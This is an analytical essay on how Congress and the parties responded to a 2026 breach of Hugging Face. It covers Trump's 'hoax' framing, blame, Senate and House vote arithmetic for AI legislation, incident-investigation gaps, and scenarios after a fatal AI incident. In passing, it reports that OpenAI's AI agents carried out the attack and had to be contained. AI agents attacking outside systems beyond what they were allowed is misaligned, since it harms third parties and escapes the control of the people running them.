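Trump doesn't seem to have gained support from the breach. In September, two-thirds of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. The incident lacked most of what makes the public rally around a president, because an American company caused it by accident, no casualties were reported, and there was no foreign enemy to unite against. Trump also told the public there was nothing to confront, instead of asking them to support him in confronting AI.

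Republican leaders sent much less consistent cues than Democrats did. On the day Trump called the danger a hoax, Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats without losing the AI race. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, rejected the word "hoax," although he wanted regulation to start with the industry. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke at the same AI event as Sanders, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

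In Zaller's model, a Republican who heard both Trump and Thune would have reasons to lean either way. That could help explain why opinion on AI regulation seems to have changed little after the breach, though most people may simply not have been following the debate. Trump's comparison with climate change could matter more over time, because it encourages Republicans, who already have firm opinions about climate policy, to treat AI as another subject on which scientists and Democrats exaggerate.

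### Blame and remedies

The parties agreed more about who was to blame for the breach than they had about who was to blame after Hurricane Katrina. Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless," and the left-leaning groups made much the same accusation. No governor or federal agency was responsible for containing the agents, so neither party had officials of its own to defend. OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly and strengthened its safeguards.

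Trump blamed the people raising the alarm, accusing unnamed people of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that only China was happy about. The groups that wrote to Congress criticized his reliance on voluntary commitments but mostly blamed OpenAI. If another breach follows, his critics will find it easier to blame him personally because he has now publicly rejected new rules.

Some Republicans' dislike of the remedies probably influenced how they described the danger. Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft contained no moratorium, so he was rejecting a much stronger remedy than the one senators were negotiating. His position resembles solution aversion, but he may have doubted the danger all along, or may have been supporting a president who did.

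Several opponents accepted that the risk was serious and objected only to a particular bill. Paul offered to study the risk, and Cantwell wanted stronger rules than the negotiators were considering. Democrats have also disagreed about kill switches. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch provision in 2024, and the two AI safety laws he signed in September 2026, on independent assessments and auditors, left that provision out.

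### Where the bills stopped

The Senate's 60-vote threshold influenced the talks even though none of these bills reached a cloture vote. Republicans held 53 seats and needed at least seven Democrats to end debate, which gave Cruz good reason to wait for an agreement before holding a committee vote.

In the House, the main obstacle was the leadership. Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who led the ten members' letter, thought several AI bills had enough support to pass and called the delay "very much a leadership issue," according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Nobody can verify that support without a vote. But Johnson could keep any bill off the floor, and he had said the government didn't need to act.

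Congress had little time before the election, which made both problems worse. After the summer break, the House had scheduled only one week of work and the Senate three. Cantwell had answered "It's June" when asked that month, before the breach, whether Congress could pass something in 2026. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* also reported in June that a broad group of Democrats preferred to delay legislation until after the midterms, when they might have more control over it.

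Trump's opposition gave negotiators another reason to hold back, since a senator gains little from a difficult compromise that the president will veto. It's hard to say which obstacle mattered most. If Trump had supported the Senate draft, the parties would still have had to settle preemption within a few weeks. But in 2001 Congress passed a much longer surveillance law in under two months, when the president wanted it and leaders of both parties cooperated.

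### Who established the facts

Most of what Congress knew about the breach came from OpenAI. The company disclosed the attack, investigated it and published a technical report in late August. METR published its own report, but Hawley complained that OpenAI had given the outside investigators too little information and that they "had limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

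Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and set a deadline of October 1. Van Hollen separately requested some of the same information. Neither party disputed that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, partly because OpenAI admitted it. A company facing lawsuits over deaths would have much more reason to keep quiet.

No federal body investigates AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates plane crashes. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to fill some of that gap. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, members will use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the cause and advise Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, lead the caucus.

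The caucus could give members of both parties the same account of an incident within days, before they settle on rival explanations. But it can't compel a company to hand over records, and it depends on contacts who may work for that company. Its members also plan to write AI bills, so they could be tempted to favor the explanation that suits their bill. The NTSB avoids this problem because it has no power to regulate.

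Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas starting in January. Several incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia's sales to China and the White House's links with the industry. These inquiries could uncover much more than a caucus can. But Republicans may distrust findings about AI safety if the same hearings also target Trump.

### The votes an AI law would need in 2027

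If every Democrat in the new Congress supports an AI bill and every member votes, it will need the following Republican support:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| House veto override | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Senate veto override | 67 | 56 | 11 |

An override takes fewer House votes if members are absent. With 420 members voting, it would take 280 votes, 21 of them from Republicans if all 259 Democrats voted for it.

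Four Republican votes for cloture look attainable. Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy all worked on AI safety bills in September 2026, and their terms run past 2027. But they supported different bills. Kennedy wants companies to control the kill switch, while Hawley wants the government to test models. Cruz was negotiating a law that would override some state rules, so a Democratic bill without that provision might lose his vote and need another Republican's.

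Preemption may be the hardest issue in assembling enough Senate votes. If a bill that overrides state laws attracted 14 Republicans but lost 12 of the 56 Democrats, it would get 58 votes, 2 short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. If the bill instead left state laws alone, kept every Democrat and attracted 5 Republicans, it would pass with 61 votes, but the Senate would be 6 votes short of overriding a Trump veto.

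A veto override looks unlikely now. Only three House Republicans signed the September letter asking for AI legislation, about a tenth of the number needed for an override. Democrats would do better to find a bill that Trump will sign, or to attach their rules to one he doesn't want to veto, such as the annual defense bill. He has demanded a single national AI standard since 2025, so he might accept safety requirements in return for one. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act makes that bargain harder because it would let states set stricter rules.

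### If the next incident kills people

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment." An AI incident that killed many people would draw more attention than the Hugging Face breach did. Whether it would produce an important law is uncertain, and people on both sides of the question are inferring from earlier disasters.

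There are good reasons to expect the parties to act together after a fatal AI incident. Voters in both parties already want more regulation, and in July Democrats and Republicans blamed the same company. Congress would also have several bills ready, as it had surveillance proposals ready in 2001. The largest developers have asked for a federal law, so they would find it awkward to oppose one then.

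Republicans would have electoral reasons to cooperate too. In one exit poll, 56 percent of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trump's administration used export controls to slow the release of Anthropic's models over security concerns, which shows that he will restrain an AI company when he thinks it necessary. He could present a new law as giving a strong president more power. A Republican president and a Democratic Congress also cooperated in the 2008 financial crisis, although the main emergency measure then was money for banks.

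One reason to expect division is that Trump has already called the danger a hoax. If AI kills people, Democrats will say that he ignored the warnings. His supporters will then have a reason to play down the deaths or blame something else, such as a careless company, foreign hackers or the victims' own security. Much the same happened with COVID-19, which didn't bring Republicans and Democrats together despite a far higher death toll.

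The proposed remedies would probably become more divisive as well. After a deadly incident, more Democrats might support a pause or Sanders's ban on superintelligence, and Republicans who fear losing to China would be voting on something much stronger than audits. The 2028 presidential campaign would be under way or close. Hickenlooper has described the next two years as an audition in which Democrats can show voters that they can deliver on AI safety, which gives Republicans a reason to block a law that Democrats have a reason to pass.

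Congress would probably pass relief for the victims quickly and might add a narrow requirement, such as mandatory incident reports. Stronger controls would be more likely to divide the parties unless Trump supported them. This is a guess, and the response could depend on what caused the incident. Trump would have an enemy to rally the country against if a foreign government's AI had carried out the attack, but not if the cause was an accident at a company he had praised.

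Trump's statements in the first few days may be the best early guide to how the parties will respond. If he blames the company and asks Congress for a specific new power, Republican legislators can support a law without opposing him, and Democrats will find it hard to refuse. If he calls the reports exaggerated, and Thune, Hawley and other Republicans who wanted guardrails in September stop calling for them or start repeating his account, the parties are probably heading toward the kind of divide that followed COVID-19.
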